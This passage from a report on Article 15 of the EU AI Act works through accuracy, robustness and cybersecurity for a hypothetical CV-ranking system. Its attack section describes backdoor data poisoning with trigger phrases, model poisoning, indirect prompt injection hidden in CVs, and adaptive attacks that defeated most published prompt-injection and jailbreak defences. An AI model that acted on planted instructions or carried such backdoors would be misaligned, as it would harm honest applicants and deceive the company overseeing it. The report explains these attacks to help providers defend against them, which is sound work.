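where p is the observed proportion, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Here p is 0.95 and n is 1,000, and the interval runs from 93.5 to 96.2 per cent. If the company repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 applicants are over fifty-five and that the system assesses 45 of them correctly. Its accuracy for this group is 90 per cent, but the interval runs from about 79 to 96 per cent. The true rate for older applicants could be sixteen points below the overall result or slightly above it.

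The test is too small to show whether the system treats older applicants worse. The system made 50 errors in the whole test. If those errors had fallen on people at random, a group of 50 people would have received five or more of them about one time in ten, according to Fisher's exact test, one of several statistical tests that AESIA lists. Most statisticians would not call that a significant difference, but it is not evidence of equal treatment either.

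The company can responsibly declare that 95 per cent of results were right in a test of 1,000 applications if it also gives the interval, the metric, the kinds of job and the period the applications came from. If a customer wants a minimum, the company can defend 93 per cent but not 95. For older applicants, it should give the count, 45 of 50, and the interval, and say that the sample was too small to show whether the results are less accurate for them. It should not state that the system is 95 per cent accurate "for all age groups".

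Better still, it can test more older applicants. Estimating a rate of about 90 per cent to within three percentage points takes some 385 cases. Because this group makes up a twentieth of applicants, a random sample would need about 7,700 applications to include that many. It can use a smaller sample by deliberately selecting extra older applicants and then weighting the results so that the overall figure reflects the real mix. Combinations of characteristics make the problem harder. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a test set can have the right proportions of women and of Black people and still be misleading about Black women.

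The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, and only if the cases are independent. One person may apply for six posts with the same CV, and if the system misreads that CV, it will probably do so six times. The company learns little more from six such errors than from one. A similar problem arises in medicine when several images come from one patient, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest splitting the data by patient. The company could likewise keep all of a person's applications together when it separates training data from test data. It could then estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling people, with all their applications, from the test set and recalculating the metric each time.

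Test cases that leak into the training data also inflate the figures. In AESIA's example of a system that detects false police reports, the provider computes a hash (a short code derived from the text) for each report and uses it to check that no report appears in both the training and test data. This catches only exact copies, because changing one comma produces a different hash. The check would miss a CV that somebody lightly edited between two applications, for example. AESIA also tells providers not to use test data when they adjust a model's settings, because doing so makes the results look better than they are.

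None of this determines whether 95 per cent is good enough. An obvious standard is human performance on the same task, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether that means the average person or the best one, and whether the system must do better on every metric. They say the answer depends on the system's role. A program that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that supports a general practitioner might still be useful if it performs less well.

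To test the ranking system, the company could have two recruiters judge the same applications independently. If the recruiters agree on 90 per cent of the applications, a system that agrees with one recruiter on 97 per cent has probably learned that recruiter's habits as well as the requirements of the job.

### Robustness as lost performance

Researchers usually measure robustness by running the same test twice, once on ordinary data and once on data that they have disturbed or taken from a different setting. Robustness is then the loss of performance:

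loss = performance on clean data − performance on disturbed or shifted data

A system is more robust if it loses less accuracy when faults occur or conditions change. Its measured robustness depends on the accuracy metric, which allows the "robustness hacking" that Nolte and colleagues warn of.

On clean files, the strict version of the ranking system finds 80 of the 150 suitable people and wrongly shortlists 20 others. Suppose the company replaces all the files with poor scans, and the system then finds only 30 suitable people and wrongly shortlists 10 others. Overall accuracy falls from 97.0 to 95.7 per cent, a loss of 1.3 points, and precision falls from 80 to 75 per cent, but recall falls from 53 to 20 per cent, a loss of 33 points. A company that declared only the loss in overall accuracy could call the system almost unaffected by scanning, even though it no longer finds most of the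 suitable people it used to shortlist.

A system can lose little accuracy under faults or changed conditions and still perform badly. A program that rejects everybody, for example, is equally accurate no matter what happens to the files it reads. Providers should therefore report accuracy with and without the fault or change, as well as the difference.

The company should choose the disturbances as carefully as the metric. For text, Tamponi and colleagues distinguish disturbances of characters, words and sentences. For the ranking system, these might be typing errors, an unfamiliar job title for the same work, and a career history in a different order. The company should also try scans, two-column layouts and missing pages, which affect the software that extracts the text.

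Any personnel system will encounter incomplete records, and the provider in AESIA's promotion example adds two safeguards for them. The system alerts staff to employees with less information than average, and it offers an alternative ranking that estimates the missing information from colleagues with complete records. The alert is clearly the better safeguard, because someone can then correct the record. The alternative ranking depends partly on what is typical of other people, which may disadvantage anyone with an unusual career. To measure the problem, the company could delete one field at a time from complete records and count how many people drop off the shortlist.

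Testing a system under changed conditions requires data from a source or period not used in training. The company could train its system on the records of nine employers and test it on the tenth, then repeat this with each employer in turn, which is called leave-one-group-out cross-validation. It could also train on older applications and test on the most recent ones. The developers of the tuberculosis classifier did a similar test with data from another country. If the company mixed all the employers' records before splitting them, the test would not show how well the system handles a new employer, because the system would already have been trained on examples from every employer.

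### Statistical, empirical and formal methods

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1 is an overview. According to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, Part 2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Tamponi and colleagues expect a third part to add tests and metrics. They criticise the series for covering only neural networks, which leaves out, for example, a ranking system built on decision trees.

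AESIA's (2025) companion guide on robustness draws on these standards to define what a robust system should keep steady. *Stability* matters mainly for classifiers, where small changes to the input should not change the result. *Sensitivity* matters mainly for systems that produce numbers, where a limited change to the input should move the output by no more than a set amount. AESIA's example is an insulin pump, which must keep every dose within the manufacturer's limits. In symbols, for an input x and every variant x′ close to it, stability requires f(x′) = f(x), and sensitivity requires |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ, where δ is the largest acceptable change.

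When a system ranks applicants, the company should limit changes both in points and in places on the list. If six hundred applicants score between 70 and 72 on a hundred-point scale, a change of two points can move somebody hundreds of places.

AESIA describes a sensitivity test for the system that detects false police reports. The risk is that a few words could lead the system to label a true complaint false, so that the police do not deal with it properly. The provider selects equal numbers of reports labelled true and false, then uses a broad list of Spanish words to randomly change 5 per cent of the words in each report. It compares the system's results for the changed reports with those for the originals.

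The guide describes the procedure but gives no results or pass mark. A weakness of the procedure is that a random replacement word can change what a report means. If "knife" becomes "umbrella", a different answer may be correct, and if the sentence turns into nonsense, it no longer resembles anything a real person would write. For CVs, the company would do better to use replacements that recruiters accept as equivalent, such as "sales assistant" for "shop assistant", and to count separately the cases where the meaning changed.

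#### Statistical methods

A statistical method uses a sample of cases, a metric and a target to show, with a stated level of confidence, whether the system meets the target. It requires only running the system, so it works for models of any size. However, the method needs many tests to show that failures are rare. If a system passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A hundred tests without a failure therefore show only that it fails less than about 3 per cent of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. The result applies only to cases like those in the sample.

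#### Empirical methods

Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. The company might install the system at one shop for a month, have recruiters check its rankings, and deliberately feed it damaged files. These tests can reveal faults nobody thought of, but they show only that the system behaved properly in the situations that came up. The number of possible situations grows quickly. Ten kinds of disturbance, each absent or present at one of three strengths, can combine in more than a million ways.

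#### Formal methods

Formal methods can check a model's behaviour on every input in a defined range. The developer supplies a mathematical description of the model, the range of inputs and a property that should hold throughout. For example, an image classifier should still recognise a particular car if somebody rotates the picture by any angle up to five degrees. Some tools translate each calculation in the network into a constraint and search for an input that breaks the property. If an exact search finds no such input, the property holds for the whole range.

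Other tools use abstract interpretation, a technique that calculates limits on the output without trying individual inputs. Suppose a simple model computes an applicant's score as 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the cut-off is 0.45, this calculation proves that no input in the range can push the applicant off the shortlist. However, the limits can be too loose. For a − a, the same method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always zero. In a deep network, this imprecision builds up from layer to layer until the tool can no longer prove a property that is true. AESIA notes that the simplest methods can handle millions of neurons per second but are imprecise, while more precise ones do not scale to large networks.

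The proof also covers only the range that the developer defined. A guarantee for one picture of a car doesn't cover the next picture, and a guarantee for all possible inputs requires somebody to define a valid input, which is easy for a temperature but very hard for a CV. Even a narrow range can contain an enormous number of texts. If twenty words in a CV each have four acceptable substitutes, there are about 95 trillion versions. Researchers can calculate limits for the transformer networks that process language, but it is much harder to prove that a large commercial model ranks CVs stably.

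AESIA's examples support this. In the promotion system example, the provider decides that no suitable formal method is available and combines statistical and empirical methods. For the police reports, AESIA does describe a "formal" method, in which the provider builds a second function from word frequencies and compares its answers with the system's. This is a useful check, but it proves nothing about untested reports, and calling it formal could mislead a provider about how much the check has proved. The software company will probably have to rely on statistical and empirical evidence too, perhaps with formal proofs for small components such as the formula that combines several scores.

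### Detecting drift

A system that passes all these tests can still get worse because the world changes. AESIA distinguishes two kinds of drift, using X for the inputs and Y for the correct outputs.

*Input drift* is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs. If the chain starts advertising to school leavers, the system will receive many more CVs with little work experience. The qualities of a good shop assistant have not changed, but the training data may have included few such CVs.

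In the other kind, *a changed input-output relation*, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input now has a different correct output. Suppose the chain installs self-service tills, and its assistants now spend most of their time helping customers and little of it handling cash. Years of till experience then count for less, so the same CVs should be ranked differently.

Input drift is easier to detect because the provider needs only the inputs. A common method is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares an old and a new sample of one numerical feature, such as months of work experience. For each value x, let F₁(x) be the share of the old sample at or below x, and F₂(x) the same share of the new sample. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

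D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

With n old and m new cases, the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if D exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(n × m)). If the company compares 1,000 applications from its training data with 500 from last month, the limit is about 0.074. If 40 per cent of the old applicants had two years' experience or less, and 52 per cent of the new ones do, then D is at least 0.12 and the company has detected drift.

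The test can give a significant result even when the rankings have not got worse. With 100,000 applications in each sample, the limit falls to 0.006, and the test will flag differences too small to matter in practice. A company that tests fifty features every month should also expect two or three false alarms a month. It therefore needs a second limit, based on how large a shift must be to affect the rankings.

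No test on the inputs alone can detect the effect of the new tills, because the CVs look the same as before. The company needs fresh correct answers, and in hiring these come late and from a biased sample. The chain learns how well people work only if it hires them, and it hires mostly from the top of the list. AESIA mentions a way to estimate performance without correct answers, using the system's confidence in its results. That may help with input drift if the system is well calibrated, but after a change in the input-output relation, its confidence scores will stay as high as before while it makes more errors. It is safer for recruiters to read a small random sample of applications from the whole list every few months, without seeing the system's ranking, and for the company to recalculate recall. Retraining may correct the drift once it is found, but it has its own risks.

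### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Nolte and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether making a model more robust makes it less accurate on ordinary data. Some of the studies they cite, published between 2019 and 2022, found that it does. Others, from 2020, concluded that a model can be both robust and accurate. Much of this research concerns deliberately crafted inputs, so its results may not apply to scanned CVs and missing pages.

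One argument that accuracy and robustness conflict is that models often gain accuracy from useful but fragile clues. The exact phrase "visual merchandiser" may pick out good candidates in the training data, and a model that relies on it will do well until an applicant describes the same work in other words. Training the model to ignore exact phrases makes it more robust but discards a useful clue. A possible reply is that better training can avoid the conflict. A model that has seen many descriptions of the same job can learn to recognise all of them, which makes it both more accurate and more robust. Tamponi and colleagues give some support to each side. They write that larger and more varied data make a system more robust, but that some training techniques that raise accuracy also make certain models easier to attack.

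For a provider, how its own candidate models compare matters more than the general dispute. Suppose one model is right on 95 per cent of clean applications and 80 per cent of scanned ones, and a second is right on 93 and 90 per cent. If a share q of applications arrives as scans, the first model is right on 95 − 15q per cent of all applications and the second on 93 − 3q per cent. The two are equal when q is one sixth, so if more than one application in six is a scan, the second model makes fewer mistakes overall, despite being less accurate on clean applications.

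With fewer scans, the first model is more accurate on average, but its error rate for people who send scans is 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the other model. If these people are mostly older applicants or people without a computer at home, choosing a model also means deciding how to treat those groups, and accuracy should be reported separately for them.

The Act leaves this decision to the provider. Nolte and colleagues expect standards to offer processes and metrics but no fixed ratio between accuracy and robustness. Annex IV does require the technical documentation to cover the provider's decisions about any trade-off between technical solutions. A company that chose the first model would have to record why. A general reference to the research literature would be a poor reason when the company could have tested both models on its own scans.

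## Protecting AI systems against attack

Tests on poor scans and missing pages show how often the ranking system fails by accident. An attacker searches for an input that makes it fail and then uses that input, so a low error rate offers little protection. Article 15(5) therefore lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Nolte and colleagues read the list as open-ended, so providers should consider other attacks too.

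The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard, prEN 18282, that would turn this list into a procedure. The May 2026 draft, *Artificial intelligence*, defines the attacks more fully than the AI Act does. Complying with the draft does not yet create a presumption of conformity, and its text may change.

### Poisoned data

In a data poisoning attack, someone manipulates the data a model learns from. An insider at the software company could mark weak applicants from one college as successful hires, and the next version of the system would favour that college. A subtler attack creates a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase in a CV. Ordinary accuracy tests will almost certainly miss a backdoor because no CV in the test set contains the trigger.

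The draft standard extends the term "data poisoning" to tampering with data that a system looks up while in use, although Article 15 mentions only the training data. If the ranking system compares each CV with stored profiles of successful employees, tampering with those profiles would count as data poisoning under the draft standard.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large language models very hard to poison. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data to make the model produce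 gibberish whenever it met a trigger phrase.

A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough to compromise models of every size tested, even though the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training data. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 per cent of that data would have had to supply some 155,000 documents of the same length.

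Gibberish is a simple, easily noticed effect, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to discreetly favour certain applicants. The largest commercial models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. But the researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. A small software company would normally use a language model this way, so it cannot assume that a few bad records will be harmless among many good ones.

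The best defences are fairly ordinary. The company can restrict who may change the hiring records, log every change and note where each record came from. Before training, it can compare the records with an earlier copy and look for unusual clusters, such as forty successful hires whose records share an odd phrase. It can also train a model without a doubtful source and see whether the rankings change. Statistical filters find crude poison more easily than poisoned records that look normal, so controlling access matters more than any filter. To remove the poison afterwards, the company needs a clean copy of the records to restore.

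### Poisoned models

Model poisoning targets the model itself. Article 15 describes it as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". The draft standard also includes tampering with a model's parameters, its architecture or the training process.

The software company might download a free language model and fine-tune it on hiring records. If somebody planted a backdoor in the original model, it may survive the fine-tuning, and the company could sell it to every customer without having made any mistake in its own data. CEN-CENELEC also describe an attack that hides malicious code in a model file, which runs when the software loads the file. Such code might copy the applicants' CVs to somebody else without affecting the rankings.

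The company can limit itself to models from publishers it has reason to trust, and check the publisher's digital signature to confirm that nobody has changed the file since its release. It can also use file formats that cannot contain executable code. However, a valid signature does not show that the model was safe when the publisher signed it. If the publisher unknowingly trained the model on 250 poisoned web pages, the file will still pass every check. The software company then faces model poisoning caused by data poisoning at the publisher, and it has no access to the poisoned data.

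### Inputs that mislead the model

An attacker who cannot alter the training data or the model can still choose the system's input. CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a small disturbance that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, such as a faint noise pattern that makes a classifier misclassify a picture. Model evasion is a broader term for any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

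Applicants have the easiest access to the ranking system because they supply its inputs. One might reword a CV until it scores well, another might hide the job advertisement in it in white text, and a third might hide an instruction to a language model. The draft standard uses the term "indirect prompt injection" for this third attack, in which the attacker places instructions in a document that the system later reads. In each case, the main victim is an honest applicant who drops from fortieth place to forty-first.

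The company can remove text that a human reader would not see, for example by converting each page to an image and comparing the words visible in the image with those in the file. It can train the model on manipulated CVs so that the model learns to ignore the manipulation. It can also instruct a language model to treat everything in a CV as information, never as a command, or use a second model to screen for suspicious passages.

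The last two kinds of defence have a poor record. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recently published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally tested against a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

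These attackers had far more computing power and many more attempts than an applicant who submits one CV and never sees its score. The results are more relevant to a business that sells CV improvements and can try thousands of versions through its clients. They also show that if the ranking system resists 1,000 known attacks, the company cannot use the 3/n rule to conclude that fewer than 0.3 per cent of future attacks will succeed, because the rule requires randomly chosen cases and attackers do not choose at random.

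Removing invisible text from CVs protects the ranking system better than telling the model to ignore it, because an instruction that never reaches the model cannot influence it. Visible instructions still reach the model, but a recruiter who opens the CV will see them.

### A defence that comes with a proof

Randomised smoothing protects against small changes to an input, including changes nobody has thought of yet. The system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and gives the most common answer. A small change by an attacker moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the input without changing the winner:

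R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

R is the guaranteed distance, and σ is the standard deviation of the normally distributed (bell-shaped) noise. p_A is a lower limit on the probability that the model gives the winning answer for a noisy copy, and p_B is an upper limit on the same probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With only two possible answers, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

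Suppose one component of the ranking system shortlists or rejects people based on two numbers, their years of experience and their skills-test score. The company counts two years, or ten points, as one unit, and sets σ to 0.5. It makes 1,000 noisy copies of one application, and the model rejects 925 of them. The company can then be 99 per cent confident that the true rejection rate for noisy copies is above 90 per cent. The guaranteed distance is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 units.

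If this applicant exaggerates her experience by one year and her score by three points, she moves the input by √(0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.58 units. That is less than 0.64, so the answer cannot change. If she adds one year and five points, the distance is 0.71, which is above 0.64. The proof then no longer rules out that she gets onto the shortlist, although she might still fail to.

More noise can reduce protection. If the company doubled σ to 1 and the rejection rate fell to 70 per cent, the guaranteed distance would shrink to 0.52. Noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49 per cent of test images against changes smaller than 0.5. A change of 0.5 is roughly equivalent to changing one colour value in one pixel by half its range. The method is also slow, because testing 1,000 copies of each of the chain's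 3,000 applications would take three million runs.

The proof does not cover larger changes, and most attacks on the ranking system are larger. Gaussian noise cannot be added to a word, and although researchers have developed versions of smoothing for word substitutions, a hidden paragraph changes far more text than these allow. Smoothing does not protect the training data or keep anything secret. It also does not show that the answer is right, because a model that wrongly rejects a good applicant will still reject them when the input changes slightly. Smoothing could be useful for a numerical component, but the company would mislead its customers if it described the whole system as certified against attack.

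### Confidentiality attacks

A confidentiality attack extracts information from a system, often just by studying its answers. CEN-CENELEC name three types. Membership inference reveals whether a person's record was in the training data. With the ranking system, an employer could use this to learn that one of its staff had applied for a job elsewhere. Model inversion reconstructs parts of the training data. Model extraction builds a working copy of the model from its answers to many questions, though an intruder can also steal the model file directly. A CV-writing business with a copy could practise against the system as often as it liked without anyone noticing, so a confidentiality attack can make evasion easier.

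Such an attack need not change the system's behaviour, so it fits awkwardly under paragraph 5. That paragraph begins with attempts to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance" and only later lists confidentiality attacks. The draft standard deals with this by following recital 76 of the AI Act, which also covers attempts to compromise a system's security properties.

The company can limit the number of queries, watch for one account that submits hundreds of nearly identical CVs, and show recruiters rounded scores, although a recruiter who sees only "high" or "low" is less likely to spot a doubtful result. Differential privacy is a stronger defence. It adds noise during training to limit how much any one person's record can affect the finished model. The company chooses a limit, ε, and adding or removing one person's record can then change the probability of any outcome by a factor of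 at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the probability can rise by at most about 10.5 per cent. Smaller values of ε protect people better but usually make the model less accurate, especially for small groups.

Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, criticised Article 15 for concentrating on training and ignoring attacks on systems in use, such as model extraction. That goes too far, because the article lists misleading inputs and confidentiality attacks, which both occur during use. Casarosa's broader complaint that the cybersecurity requirements lack detail is fair, since the article does not specify which confidentiality attacks matter or how much leakage is tolerable.

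### Model flaws

The meaning of the last item in the list, model flaws, is disputed. The draft standard defines a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system. This is close to the reading that Nolte and colleagues proposed. Such flaws can come from design choices, programming errors or too few constraints on the model's behaviour.

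A note to the definition adds that model flaws exist independently of attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the definition's phrase "is exploited". Suppose the ranking model gives longer CVs higher scores regardless of content. Under the note, this is a model flaw from the start, but under the definition it becomes one only when applicants start padding their CVs. The note makes more sense, because providers are also supposed to prevent model flaws under the draft, and they could not do so if a weakness became a flaw only after an attacker had used it. Replacing "is exploited" with "can be exploited" would solve the problem.

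Even then, long CVs pose the same problem as white text, because the provider cannot tell who padded a CV on purpose. The company should probably record this weakness under both robustness and cybersecurity.

### From a list of attacks to a procedure

Under the draft standard, the provider follows a fixed order. It first determines the relevant circumstances, including how and where customers will use the system and which assets need protection. It then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks, chooses measures, tests them and documents the result. For hidden text, the circumstances are that 3,000 members of the public compete for forty posts and submit their own files. The vulnerability is that the software reads text recruiters cannot see, and the threat is that applicants will exploit this. To estimate the risk, the company considers how likely applicants are to do so and how much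 it would harm honest applicants.

Article 15 requires measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. The draft standard has a separate clause on each of these tasks for each type of attack. "Control" is the least obvious of the five, and CEN-CENELEC define it as limiting, containing or managing the consequences over time. The software company's measures might look like this:

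| | Hidden text in a CV | Altered hiring records |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Pass only visible text to the model | Restrict who can change the records |
| Detect | Compare the file's text with an image of the page | Compare the records with an earlier copy |
| Respond | Send the CV to a recruiter | Halt the next training run |
| Resolve | Score the visible text again and correct the software | Restore the records and retrain the model |
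| Control | Have recruiters read some CVs from further down the list | Limit the weight of any one source in training |

Recruiters should check applications that contain hidden text instead of rejecting them automatically, because some applicants will have left white text in the file by accident.

The draft fills a gap in paragraph 5, which mentions only technical solutions, by covering organisational ones too, although its annex of organisational controls contains only recommendations. It also revives an old problem by referring to "malicious third parties" in its definition of cybersecurity. The Commission dropped that wording from the article in 2021, and the draft's own introduction uses "unauthorised". A provider should not treat the definition as a reason to ignore applicants who hide keywords.

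CEN-CENELEC state that "AI-specific cybersecurity risks cannot be fully eliminated" and that the standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. Nasr and colleagues easily broke published defences, so a standard that required complete protection would be impossible to meet. Providers may call a defence unattainable when it is only expensive, but an authority can at least challenge their written justification.

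### Where ordinary security law comes in

The draft standard leaves out conventional security, such as passwords, servers and software updates. Much of this falls under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). Jugel's presentation for the Commission's AI Office, *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, describes the Cyber Resilience Act as setting general rules for hardware and software products, and the AI Act as adding rules specific to AI.

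Under the essential requirements in Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. As far as the risks require, products must keep out unauthorised users, protect data from disclosure and tampering, record relevant activity and keep their basic functions available after an incident. Manufacturers must list the software components they use, test security regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally supply security updates free of charge. They must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter.

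Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system covered by that Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer formally states that the product complies, must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

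Under the third condition, a company still has to do the AI-specific work. Annex I doesn't mention poisoned data or adversarial examples, so a company could work through the whole list without considering either. The AI Act's *Recital 77*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, states that the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider such attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. The company can therefore do this work within one risk assessment.

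A declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover accuracy or robustness. A secure product can still rank people badly, for example if an update gives every CV in one format a score of zero.

Many ranking systems may not qualify for the arrangement. According to DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026), software that customers use only as an online service is generally outside the Cyber Resilience Act. If the chain's recruiters only log in to a website, the software company must satisfy Article 15 directly. If they install a program that depends on the company's servers to produce rankings, the Cyber Resilience Act covers both the program and that remote processing. A cloud provider that is at least medium-sized may also have duties under the NIS 2 Directive, but meeting them does not give it the presumption in Article 12.

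The 2026 amendment copied the rule into Article 42 of the AI Act. According to Recital 19 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this was meant to make the link between the two laws more visible without changing their relationship. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026) dates the new provision from 2 August 2026, but the provision has little practical effect until the requirements themselves apply.

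The AI Act's requirements for listed uses such as hiring apply from 2 December 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began in September 2026, but CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* confirms that the law applies in full only from 11 December 2027. Providers of AI systems for the listed uses will therefore have to meet Article 15 of the AI Act for nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies. A company that releases its ranking system on 6 December 2027 should not count on the presumption and should prepare separate evidence. AI in regulated products is not affected, because its requirements apply from August 2028.

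### What is appropriate when attacks become cheaper

Paragraph 5 requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and both can change while a system is in use, partly because of AI itself. Jugel warns that advanced general-purpose models can exploit vulnerabilities, create adaptive malware, and automate cyberattacks or phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords and other secrets). Automation reduces the effort each attempt takes, so a provider cannot dismiss a weakness merely because exploiting it used to take an expert many hours.

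Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. If a break-in would expose 3,000 applicants' files and has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, the expected number of people affected is 30 a year. If cheaper attacks raise the chance to 5 per cent, the number rises to 150, even if the software company has changed nothing. A protection that was excessive for the old risk may be appropriate for the new one. For instance, monthly security updates may be too slow if attackers can exploit a published weakness within a day.

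Accepted practice also limits the provider's duty, and it is likely to change more slowly than the risk. Easier attacks therefore do not oblige a provider to adopt every experimental defence, but they make ordinary security more urgent, because automated tools can also search for weak passwords and missing updates. A company that spent its budget on randomised smoothing but left the hiring records behind a shared password would find it very hard to argue that its security was appropriate.

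## Backup, redundancy and fail-safe plans

Something will eventually go wrong with the software company's ranking system, however well the company protects it, and the company will need a way to recover. Article 15 leaves most of this to the provider. It treats backups and fail-safe plans as forms of redundancy, although the three work differently and each fails in situations where another would help.

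A *backup* is a stored copy used to restore the system. *Redundancy* means having a duplicate or alternative component that takes over when another fails. A *fail-safe plan* describes how to stop the system safely or move it to a safer mode.

If a server burns out, a duplicate can take over within seconds, while restoring a backup may take hours. But if a chain of shops uses an AI system to rank job applicants, and a Sunday-night update makes it give every CV in one format a score of zero, a duplicate won't help because it runs the same update. The company then needs a backup of the previous version. Somebody has to restore that backup, however, and the recruiters might not notice the problem until Thursday. A fail-safe plan could stop the system on Monday morning, although the company would then have no rankings until somebody restored the old version.

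Companies sometimes mistake a live mirror for a backup. A live mirror immediately copies every change to a second machine, so if someone deletes the hiring records, the mirror deletes them too.

### What a learning system must copy

| Component | What the company cannot do without a copy |
|---|---|
| Weights of each released model | Return to an earlier model without training it again |
| Training data, with the source and date of each record | Find bad records, remove them and retrain |
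| Code, including text extraction and the versions of outside software | Turn a CV into the kind of input the model learned from |
| Configuration, such as cut-offs and instructions to a language model | Turn the same scores into the same shortlist |
| Logs of inputs, scores and versions | Find the applicants whom a fault affected |

The weights (the model's parameters) are useless without the software that prepares their input. Suppose the model was trained on work experience counted in months, and a software update starts counting it in years. An applicant with three years' experience is then entered as 3 instead of 36. Restoring the weights would not fix this error, because the weights have not changed. The company should therefore store the components as a set and record which versions worked together.

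Logs matter most once the old version is running again, because the chain still has to find the people whom the system wrongly scored at zero and review their applications. Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but it does not require them to keep a second copy.

### The Spanish supervisor's advice

Although Article 15 makes backups optional, AESIA treats them as something every provider will need. Its guide on robustness lists four tasks:

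1. copy data, models, algorithms, logs and records of model runs automatically
2. make sure the same components can fail safely throughout the lifecycle
3. have tools ready to carry out a recovery plan after a failure
4. be able to reproduce the model and trace where its data came from, so as to notice changes in the data that weaken it.

In non-binding guidance, AESIA recommends keeping backup copies and the recovery plan both locally and elsewhere, ideally on a second device or in secure cloud storage. It also suggests counting how many data restores fail.

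AESIA's example is a system that detects false police reports and must work whenever somebody files a complaint at any station. The provider runs it in data centres at different locations, with duplicate storage and application servers, and capacity grows automatically with demand. An automated tool tests each new version's parts, how they work together and the version's accuracy, then installs it everywhere.

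The example's design protects well against fires and power cuts. But the tool installs the same version at every site, so the only protection against a bad update is the testing before release. The example includes no earlier version to return to, although AESIA's own list calls for copies of models. The provider could reduce the risk by updating one site first and leaving the others on the old version for a day.

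AESIA also expects deployers to know the provider's backup and fail-safe plans and, if they run the system on their own premises, to follow the provider's installation and maintenance instructions exactly.

### Backup duties in other laws

Firmer duties to keep copies, and to check that they work, come from outside the AI Act.

| | Copies to restore from | Tests of recovery | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
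| AI Act, Article 15 | optional | not mentioned | optional |
| GDPR, Article 32 | ability to restore personal data, as appropriate | regular tests of security measures, as appropriate | resilient systems, as appropriate |
| NIS 2 implementing regulation | required | required regularly | required, at least in part |
| DORA, Articles 11 and 12 | required | required, at least yearly for recovery plans | required, except for the smallest firms |
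| UK code and ETSI standard (both voluntary) | "should" be able to restore a good state | "shall" test the recovery plan | not specified |

#### The GDPR

Of these laws, only the GDPR certainly binds both companies in the example. It applies to organisations that handle personal data for their own purposes or on someone else's behalf. Article 32 requires them to have security that matches the risk. Where appropriate, this includes the ability to restore access to personal data promptly after a physical or technical incident.

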